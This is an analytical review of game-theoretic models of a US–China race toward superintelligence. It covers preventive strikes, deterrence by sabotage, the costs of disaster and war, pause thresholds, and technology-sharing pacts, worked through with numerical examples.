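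MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can retaliate after being hit. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM relies on preventive sabotage rather than retaliation. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives as long as both sides can strike back, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that an AI race has no equivalent, because a state that built an AI it could control would dominate its rival too completely to fear punishment. This argument rules out retaliation after the race but not a strike before it ends, which is the only kind the worked game allows. Unlike a nuclear power, which can wait until it has been attacked, the laggard must act on a forecast, because by the time it has proof of a breakthrough, it may be too late to strike.

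The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for deterrence, and each has a counterpart in the worked game.

| Condition for deterrence | Counterpart in the game |
|---|---|
| The unwanted action requires crossing a red line | The leader cannot win without racing |
| The deterrer can monitor the red line | The laggard sees the leader's choice |
| The deterrer can communicate it clearly | The leader knows how the laggard will respond |
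| The deterrer is credibly able to act | A strike works at least 29% of the time |
| It is credibly willing to act | A strike costs the laggard less than 0.184 |
| The threatened harm exceeds the possible gain | b is greater than (1 − r)u |
| The deterred party responds to costs and benefits | The leader chooses its highest payoff |

The list does not include the condition that a state will not be attacked if it stays behind the red line. The game requires this condition because a leader that expects to be attacked either way will race. The condition may be hard to meet in practice, since close monitoring can also help prepare sabotage.

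Firms can threaten to race as well as to sabotage each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves today because each expects the other to race if it speeds up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a similar threat in an agreement to pause AI development for 36 months, in which the leader would respond to a rival's cheating by restarting the race. In its main scenario, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for keeping to the pause throughout. Facing an 80% risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, so its threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4 at the baseline cost of monitoring.

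In a variant where racing is safer, with a 28% risk, the leader's threat is credible from the beginning, but the pause is also worth less. The agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the baseline cost of monitoring, or until month 5.3 at half that cost.

A strike avoids the first of these difficulties because the state that carries it out does not have to run an 80% risk of catastrophe. In the worked game, the threat to strike is credible when the laggard would face defeat if it raced, however dangerous the technology still is. But while the leader's programme is unfinished, a real laggard would have to judge whether it faces defeat, whereas in the game it already knows that the leader will win.

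## Judging when a rival is close enough to attack

Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons. A state that wants to keep a rival from getting a bomb can attack too early and fight an unnecessary war, or wait too long and find that the rival already has one. Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a strong state that sees only part of what its rival is doing and attacks when it thinks the rival is close to getting one.

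### Watching a weapons programme

The strong state in the model already has nuclear weapons. Its rival must master two stages to build them, such as enriching uranium and then making a working warhead. Each period has four steps:

1. The strong state receives any new intelligence and decides whether to attack.
2. If it does not attack, it offers the rival a share of whatever they are disputing, and the rival accepts or goes to war.
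3. If there is peace, the rival decides whether to work on the weapon.
4. Chance determines whether the work succeeds. The rival completes the first stage with probability ε and the second with probability λ, and it can complete both in one period if it is lucky.

Each period, the strong state learns the rival's true stage with probability σ and otherwise learns nothing. Once the rival has the weapon, both sides know it, and the strong state's chance of winning a war falls from p to pn. A war ends the game. The winner keeps everything from then on, and the two sides bear costs of cA and cB in every period.

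Without an agreement that rewards restraint, the rival always works on the weapon, because having it will bring larger concessions. If the strong state knows that the rival has reached the second stage, it attacks when

δλ(p − pn − cA − cB) / (1 − δ) > 1 − p + cA,

where δ is again how much a state values the next period relative to this one. The left side is what the strong state can expect to lose by giving the rival one more chance to finish, after subtracting the costs of war that it avoids. The right side is what it gives up now by fighting. In peace it could demand the whole of this period's prize, since the rival will put up with getting nothing while it waits for the weapon.

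Suppose that the weapon would reduce the strong state's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.6, war costs each side 0.05 per period, and δ is 0.95. The strong state then attacks if the rival's chance of finishing the weapon each period is above about 4%. If the weapon would reduce the strong state's chance of winning only to 0.8, the shift in power is no larger than the combined cost of war, so the strong state never attacks, however close the rival is to finishing.

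The strong state usually doesn't know the rival's stage, so it has to estimate it. As time passes without news, the rival is more likely to have completed the first stage. But the rival still has no weapon, which suggests it may be stuck in the first stage. The table shows how these two pieces of evidence combine when the rival has a 30% chance per period of completing the first stage.

| Periods without news | Chance that the rival is in the second stage, if that stage is hard (λ = 0.1) | The same chance if the second stage is easy (λ = 0.5) |
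|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% |
| 5 | 77% | 38% |
| 10 | 94% | 42% |

When the second stage is easy, the strong state's estimate of the chance that its rival is in that stage never rises above 43%, because a rival that had reached it would probably have finished by now. If the strong state would attack a rival it knew was in the second stage, it may also attack after enough periods without news. Bas and Coe call such a war mistaken if the rival turns out to still be in the first stage. The rival did want the weapon, but it was further from having one than the strong state thought. Attacking could still have been rational, because waiting for proof would have given the rival more chances to finish.

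The same two states can therefore end up at war or at peace depending on luck. *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, an earlier version of the paper, matches several possible outcomes to historical cases. The Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, before the United States had seen enough reason to attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria when it learned how far they had progressed. In the 1990s, the United States prepared for war with Iraq until inspectors found that its weapons programmes were still rudimentary. For an attack made on suspicion alone, the earlier version cites Egypt attacking Israel in the 1960s, perhaps out of fear of an Israeli bomb. This example is weaker, because Israel struck first in the 1967 war.

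In the model, a rival that can master the technology much faster is generally less likely to get the weapon, because the strong state attacks sooner. If the strong state's intelligence about the rival is poor, improving it can make the rival more likely to get the weapon. The strong state becomes more willing to wait for news, and it holds off longer when the news is reassuring, which gives the rival more time.

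To test the theory, Bas and Coe compared past attacks with intelligence estimates. They counted a programme as close to success if US intelligence judged that it could plausibly finish within four years. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the chance of a preventive attack was about 6% for programmes close to success and 1.9% for others. States were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider attacking when a programme was close.

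This supports the idea that states wait, but also shows that they usually don't attack even when a rival seems close. The record contains few attacks, and Bas and Coe mostly had to use American estimates even when another country was the likely attacker. In the earlier version of their paper, they also warned that counting each year of a programme as a separate case can make patterns look stronger than they are.

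### Attacking a state that may not be arming

The rival in that model always has a weapons programme, but Iraq had none when the United States invaded in 2003. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses the invasion to illustrate a theory in which the strong state doesn't know whether its rival is arming at all.

"Known Unknowns: Power Shifts, Uncertainty, and War" (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) starts from the observation that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If a strong state can see a weaker rival's investment, the threat of preventive war deters the rival from arming, and there is peace. If it can't, the rival may try to arm in secret and reveal the weapon only when it is too late to attack. The strong state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming.

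A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a war can be rational. Suppose a weapon would let the weaker state take an extra 0.4 of a disputed prize from the strong state. A preventive war always stops the weapon, but each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Attacking is worthwhile for the strong state if the chance that its rival is arming is above 0.1/0.4, or 25%, so it may attack even when it thinks the rival is probably innocent. If the weapon would shift less than 0.1 of the prize, the strong state would never attack.

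The outcome then depends on how often the strong state can detect arming. If it detects arming at least 62% of the time, the weaker state does not arm and there is no war. If it detects arming only half the time, both states randomize in equilibrium. The weaker state arms 40% of the time, and the strong state attacks 40% of the time when it has detected no arming. Three-quarters of these attacks are on a state that was not arming.

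Such mistakes become more common when war is less costly. If war cost the strong state only 0.05, it would attack once the chance that its rival was arming reached 12.5%, and seven-eighths of its attacks without evidence would be on a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against targets that are not arming.

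The theory fits the way American leaders argued for invading Iraq. President Bush said in October 2002 that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Even a modest chance of a weapons programme could justify an attack if a nuclear-armed Iraq would be very dangerous and a war to prevent it would bring small losses.

But the war cost the United States far more than the administration expected. In the example, a cost of 0.3 instead of 0.1 would raise the required chance of arming from 25% to 75%. The theory explains why a government with certain beliefs might start such a war, but does not show that those beliefs were reasonable.

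### Is there a finish line in AI?

In the AI race, the laggard is usually the state deciding whether to attack the leader. The laggard may have no equivalent of a nuclear test to watch for. Delaney notes that reaching superintelligence a week early would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and to be uneven across fields. No single step would then give one side overwhelming power.

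The lack of a clear finish line doesn't by itself prevent an attack. The earlier version of Bas and Coe's paper argues that their results hold for a programme with any number of stages, as long as the strong state would tolerate some stages and attack at others. The speed of the shift matters more. In the example where the strong state's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.6, suppose the fall is certain and happens in equal steps, one per period. If it takes 20 periods, the strong state tolerates it. If it takes ten, the strong state still attacks at the start.

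With a discount factor δ of 0.95, a period is roughly a year, so small steps could still add up to a dangerous shift over the months to years that Delaney estimates. Mazarr's point about unevenness is a better reason to expect peace. If AI brings large gains in some fields but little in others, the total shift in power may never exceed the cost of a war.

### What an outsider can see

In Bas and Coe's model, the strong state knows how hard each stage of weapons development is and how much the weapon will change the balance of power. It may go a long time without learning which stage its rival has reached, but the information it gets is always true. The earlier version of the paper acknowledges that false reports, whether they overstate or understate the rival's progress, would make mistaken wars more likely.

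A laggard in AI may know much less. Delaney expects China to track American progress closely, because American AI projects are probably not secure enough to keep China out. But finding out what a system can do now is easier than predicting how its successors will change the balance of power. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could have good information about American progress and still not see the danger.

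A laggard that fears a breakthrough but cannot tell how close the leader is may attack on suspicion, while one that doesn't know whether a breakthrough would matter has less reason to attack. *Peaceful Uncertainty* supports the latter claim with a model in which states must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than standard models predict.

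If automated research made the last stage of AI development very fast, a long silence would be less alarming, as in the right-hand column of the table, but each extra period of waiting would be riskier. Bas and Coe found that the second effect usually outweighs the first, so the strong state attacks sooner.

### How long a strike would last

War in Bas and Coe's model settles the dispute permanently, and their historical test also assumes that a successful strike does lasting damage. For example, they treat Iraq as starting again from the first stage after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981. An attack on data centres might destroy much of the leader's hardware but spare its researchers and their knowledge, so the leader could resume from a late stage once it had replaced the hardware.

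The value of a strike depends heavily on how long it delays the rival. Suppose a breakthrough is imminent and would permanently reduce the laggard's share of everything at stake by 0.3, and the laggard discounts the future by 5% a year. Preventing the breakthrough forever would be worth the full 0.3 to the laggard. A five-year delay would be worth about 0.07, and a six-month delay less than 0.01. Unless the laggard would lose very little by striking, it would need a long delay to make a strike worthwhile. This calculation doesn't show whether a long delay is physically possible.

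### An attacker that is also racing

Stafford and colleagues point out that the attacker in Bas and Coe's model is not itself racing, because it already has nuclear weapons and only wants to stop its rival from getting them. In an earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2011), Bas and Coe considered two states that can both acquire a new weapon.

A laggard that is racing has another reason to wait, because it may catch up without fighting. A close rival therefore has less reason to fear defeat, but it may also gain more from a strike. If it is four months behind, delaying the leader by six months puts it ahead, while a laggard two years behind would still be well behind. A brief delay that would be almost worthless to Bas and Coe's strong state could decide a close race.

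The leader would also have more reason to retaliate, since it could not treat the attack as purely defensive. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own. The leader might even strike first to protect its lead.

Bas and Coe's model fits the laggard's attack less well than it fits a scenario in which a state that already had very advanced AI might use force to stop others from getting it, much as the model's strong state does with nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They think war over such AI is unlikely, but more likely to preserve one state's monopoly than to prevent one.

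### Poor intelligence and vague thresholds

Mazarr argues against deterrence by sabotage, as proposed in MAIM, by pointing to the problems of detection. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He also warns that both sides would watch each other so anxiously that a misreading could lead to war.

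If states refused to attack without reliable intelligence, poor intelligence would weaken deterrence but also make war less likely. Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests that the more serious concern is that states will attack on weak evidence. Such evidence does not stop a rational state from attacking if it fears the shift in power enough and expects to lose little by attacking. Mazarr thinks that leaders will stay calm because they will see that progress is gradual, and notes that neither the United States nor China seems to expect a sudden shift so far. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a single clear threshold could change them.

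Delaney gives the best reply in a review of the debate, arguing that deterrence can work without a clear threshold. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the risk still makes it more cautious. A laggard could also show what it won't tolerate by escalating gradually. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a wider war.

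Gradual escalation is the stronger part of this reply, because the laggard can be less certain when the attack is less damaging to itself. Suppose the laggard would lose 0.001 of everything at stake by launching a cyberattack that delayed the leader by six months. With the same 0.3 loss and 5% discount rate as before, it would need to be only about 13% sure that a breakthrough was imminent. If it would lose 0.05 by launching a missile strike that delayed the leader by five years, it would need to be about 74% sure. Mazarr's objection is therefore convincing for missile strikes but much less so for cyberattacks.

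However, a laggard that acts on a 13% chance will usually be wrong. Many of its attacks would hit a leader that was far from a breakthrough or deliberately holding back, and attacking a leader that was holding back would remove its reason for restraint.

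## How the costs of war and disaster change the choice to race

A leading state that nobody will attack may still hold back if racing could end in a catastrophe that it would suffer too. Four models include such a catastrophe in the payoffs of states deciding whether to race. Their conclusions differ, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about whether a state can avoid the catastrophe by holding back.

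### One cost for accidents and war

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing AGI, which they describe as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x of building it, where x is less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c.

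| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

The cost c covers misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, and instability between great powers. War is therefore part of this cost in the model, and neither country can choose to go to war.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. Accelerating while the rival stays at baseline raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. In general, this gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the gain is greater than c. If c is 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone and 6 if both stay at baseline, so both accelerate and get 5.

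With c at 3, accelerating alone is worth only 5, so a country that trusts its rival to stay at baseline will do the same. But if the rival accelerates, the country gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by staying at baseline. The game now has two equilibria, one where both countries stay at baseline and one where both accelerate, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. Because the cost c appears in both entries of the right-hand column, a country that is sure its rival will accelerate does so too, however large c is.

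This depends on the cost, c, being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing. If c were 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do, a country whose rival accelerates would get 3 by staying at baseline and 2 by accelerating too. Each country would then want to accelerate only if the other did not.

The cost c represents accidents better than it represents war. It arrives with AGI, falls equally on both countries, and leaves the winner with its prize. A preventive strike would come earlier and aim to stop a rival from winning. The model also cannot represent a strike that stops AGI altogether, because one country always builds it. Abraham and colleagues list eleven possible extensions, including private information and sequential moves, but they do not include an attack.

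In a second version, the countries choose their pace each round until AGI arrives. A country can now punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating itself from then on. If intermediate progress earns nothing, restraint can last when c is greater than the one-round gain multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. In the example, with a 10% chance per round, c has to exceed only 0.2 instead of 2. A country that cheats has better odds for just one round but exposes itself to the shared cost for the rest of the race.

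A country's threat to accelerate if its rival does is believable because accelerating is always the best reply. The threat fails if the country cannot detect the rival's cheating or if AGI is likely to arrive before the country can respond. Restraint is easier if a slower pace earns more from intermediate products, and harder if a country can make large early profits by accelerating alone.

### When both sides would rather nobody built it

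The usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is dangerous in three ways.

The first danger is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack data centres and chip factories, hoping the fighting will stay limited. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, although it is preventive in the sense used here. A state could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The second danger is loss of control. A large military advantage would require very fast progress, which would leave little time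 to develop ways to control the AI. The third danger is domestic upheaval, because the few people in charge of the AI would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. They describe the result as a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

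- 10 to each state if neither builds it;
- 2 to a state that builds it alone;
- 1 to each if both build it;
- 0 to a state that holds back while its rival builds.

The printed table matches this order only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. The game has two equilibria, one where neither state builds and one where both do. The argument depends on the assumption that a state sure of its rival's restraint would rather hold back, for a payoff of 10, than win alone, for a payoff of 2.

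With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work. They also say that their analysis would hold if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint. There would still be two equilibria, but if mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, each state would have to be 91% sure that the other would hold back.

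They give their own example, in which trust matters a great deal. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. So a real chance of disaster is not enough to make states prefer restraint, contrary to what Katzke and Futerman suggest. The danger also has to be large compared with what the state gains by winning or avoids by not losing.

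*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how likely a disaster must be for the race to become a trust dilemma. In its model, a pause by both sides is worth 0, and a state that builds alone wins unless there is a disaster. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster, the chance of disaster must exceed W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal.

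The harm from losing the race does not appear in this condition, because a state considering breaking a mutual pause has a rival that is not building anything. But it does affect how much the states must trust each other. Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a state holds back when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is worth −5, it has to be more than 71% sure. States that fear defeat could therefore keep racing even though both would prefer to stop.

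In Katzke and Futerman's game, as in Abraham and colleagues', war is a cost and states choose only whether to build. But Katzke and Futerman's written argument describes a war that the other side decides to start. Suppose winning alone would be worth 12 if nobody attacked, and the prospect of an attack lowers this to 2. If the restrained state would not attack, winning alone is worth 12 again, which is more than mutual restraint, and the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fixing the payoffs in advance therefore means assuming whether a state would fight, which is the question the bargaining theory of war was designed to study.

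The three dangers also harm different people. A loss of control harms everyone, while domestic upheaval mainly harms the state that wins. Leaders who expected to be in charge of the AI might not count it as a cost at all.

### Why a larger disaster may deter nobody

Tan considers a later moment, when the technology is ready and each state must decide whether to deploy it first. Let V be the value of the technology, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it works safely. If it fails, both states lose D. In the simplest case, a state that lets its rival deploy first gets nothing from the rival's success.

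Deploying first is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so a state prefers to deploy first whenever V is greater than I/π. If I is 1 and π is 0.9, this threshold is about 1.1, whether the loss from a disaster, D, is 10 or 100.

Tan compares this with a nuclear first strike. Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's ability to retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation if it fails. Not striking keeps the peace, which is worth 0. The strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the same values of I and π, raising D from 10 to 100 increases this threshold from about 2.2 to 12.2.

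The two thresholds differ only because the payoff from waiting differs. Suppose V is 5 and D is 100. A state that deploys first can expect −6.5, and a state that waits for its rival to deploy can expect −10. Each state therefore deploys, although both would get 0 if neither did. Tan calls the range of V where states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". When D rises from 10 to 100, the top of this region rises from 2.2 to 12.2 but the bottom stays at 1.1, so a worse disaster doesn't make either state more careful.

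Tan's formula is easy to extend to a rival that might also wait. The table shows how valuable the technology must be for a state to deploy first.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Threshold if D is 10 | Threshold if D is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 0% | 2.2 | 12.2 |

The top row shows Tan's AI race, and the bottom row has the same thresholds as the nuclear case. Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the disaster matter again.

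This also explains most of Tan's disagreement with Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough cost makes restraint stable. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each state assumes its rival will accelerate. In Abraham and colleagues' model too, c has no effect on a country whose rival accelerates. The two models differ in whether states can still hope for mutual restraint.

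Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that people survive, would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of D. This is too strong unless each state is certain that the other will deploy. If each saw a 10% chance that the other would wait, an accident that raised their estimates of D from 10 to 100 would nearly double the threshold. The accident might also make each state think the other more likely to wait.

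The prospect of disaster can even encourage deployment if a state believes that it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 89%, with D at 100. Letting the rival go first adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 1, which equals the cost of deployment. The state would therefore deploy even a technology with no value. This resembles the case of the leader that deploys early to forestall a reckless laggard, but here the leader may be mistaken and the laggard just as careful.

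A Lowy Institute article presenting the argument for a wider audience adds that states see certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. This fear of defeat is part of why states hurry, and it is separate from the cancellation that keeps danger from slowing the race. If a rival's success would lower a state's payoff by 1, the threshold for deploying falls from 1.1 to 0.1, even if no disaster is possible.

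Tan's AI race does not include war, since neither state can attack and nuclear war serves only as a comparison. But Tan does consider a penalty X that falls only on the deploying state if its AI fails. The threshold then becomes (I + (1 − π)X)/π. This is the nuclear formula with X in place of D, so a larger penalty again deters deployment. X has to be 2D to make a state as cautious as would be best for both states together.

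Tan suggests that a regulator collect a deposit in advance and keep it if a developer deploys without a safety certificate. The developer would then lose the deposit whether or not the AI failed, but in Tan's formula the penalty applies only after a failure. A penalty that didn't depend on failure could be much smaller. If the chance of failure were 10%, losing 0.2D for certain would have the same effect as losing 2D only after a failure. States have no regulator above them, so the most likely source of such a penalty is another state.

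### When a leader and a laggard would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* keeps the shared disaster but allows one state to be ahead. A state that races and wins causes a disaster 15% of the time, while a state that pauses takes no risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − e, and a disaster harms each state by C. C can be far greater than 1, so a disaster can be much worse than losing. The model also leaves out war, since neither state can attack and C covers only the harm from uncontrolled AI.

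The paper derives the lowest C at which each state would pause. Let Q be the chance that its rival wins if both make the same choice, and let m be decisiveness, which the paper expresses through its inverse and calls technological uncertainty. To avoid confusion with enmity, exp stands for the exponential function. A state pauses under these conditions:

- If its rival pauses, C must be at least (e/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15m)) × Q − 1.
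- If its rival races, C must be at least (0.85e/0.15) × (exp(0.15m) − 1) × Q − 1.

The table gives the thresholds for an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 10, one of the cases the paper plots. "Any" means the state pauses even if C is zero, because it would still lose the prize in a disaster.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
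|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Any | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.3 | Any | Any | 3.9 | 17.8 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway and racing adds little to its chances. It makes the laggard less willing to pause. With an advantage of 0.1, both states race when C is 2 and both pause when C is 5. When C is 3, either both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. With an advantage of 0.2 and C at 3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard races.

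Lower enmity or decisiveness reduces the thresholds. For equal states, if enmity drops to 0.7, the threshold for joining a rival's pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the threshold for pausing while a rival races falls to 5.9. If decisiveness drops to 5 instead, the threshold for joining a rival's pause falls by about the same amount, and the threshold for pausing while a rival races falls to 2.2.

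If its rival pauses, a state will also pause whenever C exceeds e/0.15 − 1, regardless of the gap or how decisive the race is. When the enmity e is 1, this threshold is about 5.7. The condition in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same threshold for a 15% risk, although the two models describe a pause differently.

In this model, the size of the disaster still matters when the rival races, because a state that pauses may win and prevent the disaster. Tan's follower never wins, so its caution can't prevent the disaster. This reason for caution is weak for the laggard when the leader races, as the thresholds in the last column show. At an advantage of 0.3, a disaster would have to be nearly 18 times as bad as a safe win is good before the laggard would pause.

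The model understates what states would give up by pausing. In the model, two states that both pause still finish the race, but safely, and one of them gets the prize. Under a real moratorium, neither would get it while the moratorium lasted. If a mutual pause were worth nothing and a state that raced alone always won, C would have to reach 5.7, rather than 1.6, before equal states kept to the pause.

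*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments are raising their estimates of C. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, and a declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. These show growing concern, but a government can sign a declaration without believing that a disaster would be several times as bad as winning is good. Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of the danger. One would expect this if C were still below the thresholds, or if each state were sure that the other would race.

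### Shared costs and imposed costs

The effect of a cost on a state's choice to race depends on whether the state can avoid that cost by holding back. Restraint protects a state in a nuclear standoff, but an AI disaster may harm a state that held back just as much as the state that caused it.

Abraham and colleagues' game shows how much this matters. The table starts from the earlier example with c = 1, where both countries accelerate, and adds a cost of 3 in two ways. In the second row, both countries bear the added cost if either accelerates. In the third row, a country bears it only if it accelerates itself.

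| | Stay, if rival stays | Accelerate, if rival stays | Stay, if rival accelerates | Accelerate, if rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Extra shared cost of 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Penalty of 3 for accelerating | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Both changes make mutual restraint an equilibrium. With the shared cost, however large, mutual acceleration remains a second equilibrium. Any penalty above 2 removes it, because a country then does better at baseline even if its rival accelerates.

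A rival can impose such a penalty by attacking, but the threat matters only if the rival would carry it out. In this game, the attacker gains nothing from damaging the accelerating country alone. If a strike also restored even odds in the race, it would raise the attacker's chance of being first from 25% to 50%. That gain is worth 2, so the attacker would strike if it would lose less than 2 by doing so. The laggard in the worked strike game has the same kind of motive, since its attack can turn a defeat into a standoff.

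Including a deliberate war in c is misleading because a rational country attacks only if it expects to do better than by waiting. The option to fight therefore cannot leave it worse off against a rival that is already racing. Including war in c instead lowers the payoff of the country at baseline as much as that of the country that accelerated. This would be reasonable for a war that neither side chose, such as a crisis that got out of hand, but for a preventive strike it overstates the laggard's loss and omits its chance to stop the leader.

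To enforce a treaty, Katzke and Futerman rely on an imposed cost, the prospect of conflict, which they think might be enough to keep states from building superintelligence. Mazarr doubts the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that a state that could reach superintelligence before an attack could ignore the threat. If Mazarr is right, the expected penalty may be too small to change the choice to race, even if a war would be terrible.

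A shared cost can restrain a racing state without a credible attacker, but only if that state believes in the danger. A government that dismisses loss of control will put c close to zero and accelerate, though it could still fear an air strike on its data centres. Risk compensation can also undo restraint that depends on shared danger. If better safety lowers c from 3 to 1 in Abraham and colleagues' game, two countries that had both stayed at baseline will both accelerate, and each will get a payoff of 5 instead of 6. A penalty of 3 would keep them at baseline.

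An imposed cost does not deter a country from racing if the country suffers the cost whatever it chooses. This happens in Root's model, where each side does better by sabotaging its rival even if the rival cooperates. If an attack lowered every payoff in Abraham and colleagues' original game by 3, both countries would still accelerate.

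## Deals and promises that could prevent a strike

A leader that wants to avoid an attack can share some of its progress with the laggard now, or promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage against it later, instead of relying on defences or threats of retaliation. With either offer, the laggard has to believe that the leader will keep its word as it grows stronger.

### Trading technology for restraint

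*The IAEA Solution* is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the paper's model, two states research AI. Each period, a state can pay 1 for a chance of a discovery, but its research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery by the leading state may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains and the loser suffers in every period. Ordinary discoveries also bring benefits, which the states split if they both have the knowledge. If only one state has it, that state gets the whole benefit.

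Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader shares nothing when it reaches transformative AI. If the leader breaks this schedule or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

The prospect of a race enforces the pact, so no outside authority has to. Under the pact, the leader is sure to win and suffers fewer accidents, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Each side keeps to the pact as long as a race would leave it worse off, which depends on how far ahead the leader is.

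In one of the paper's examples, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of −4. The gap in the table is counted in discoveries. The laggard's chances of winning follow from the paper's settings.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Leader | Laggard | Result |
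|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Would share | Would keep researching | Race |
| 2 | 24% | Would share | Would stop | Pact |
| 3 | 17% | Would stop sharing | Would stop | Race |

The pact fails if the gap between leader and laggard is too small or too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up when the gap is one, and the leader is too safe to keep sharing when it is three or more. By keeping a discovery to itself, the leader gains an extra 0.45 per period, which has a present value of 8.55. If the laggard has no hope of winning, the leader loses only about 6.4 from the race that follows, because of the laggard's accidents and because the laggard learns slightly faster than it would under the pact. The leader therefore shares only if a race would also put its victory in real danger.

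Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier to reach. If the penalty for losing in this example is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader won't share, however large or small the gap is, because defeat is no longer bad enough to make sharing worthwhile.

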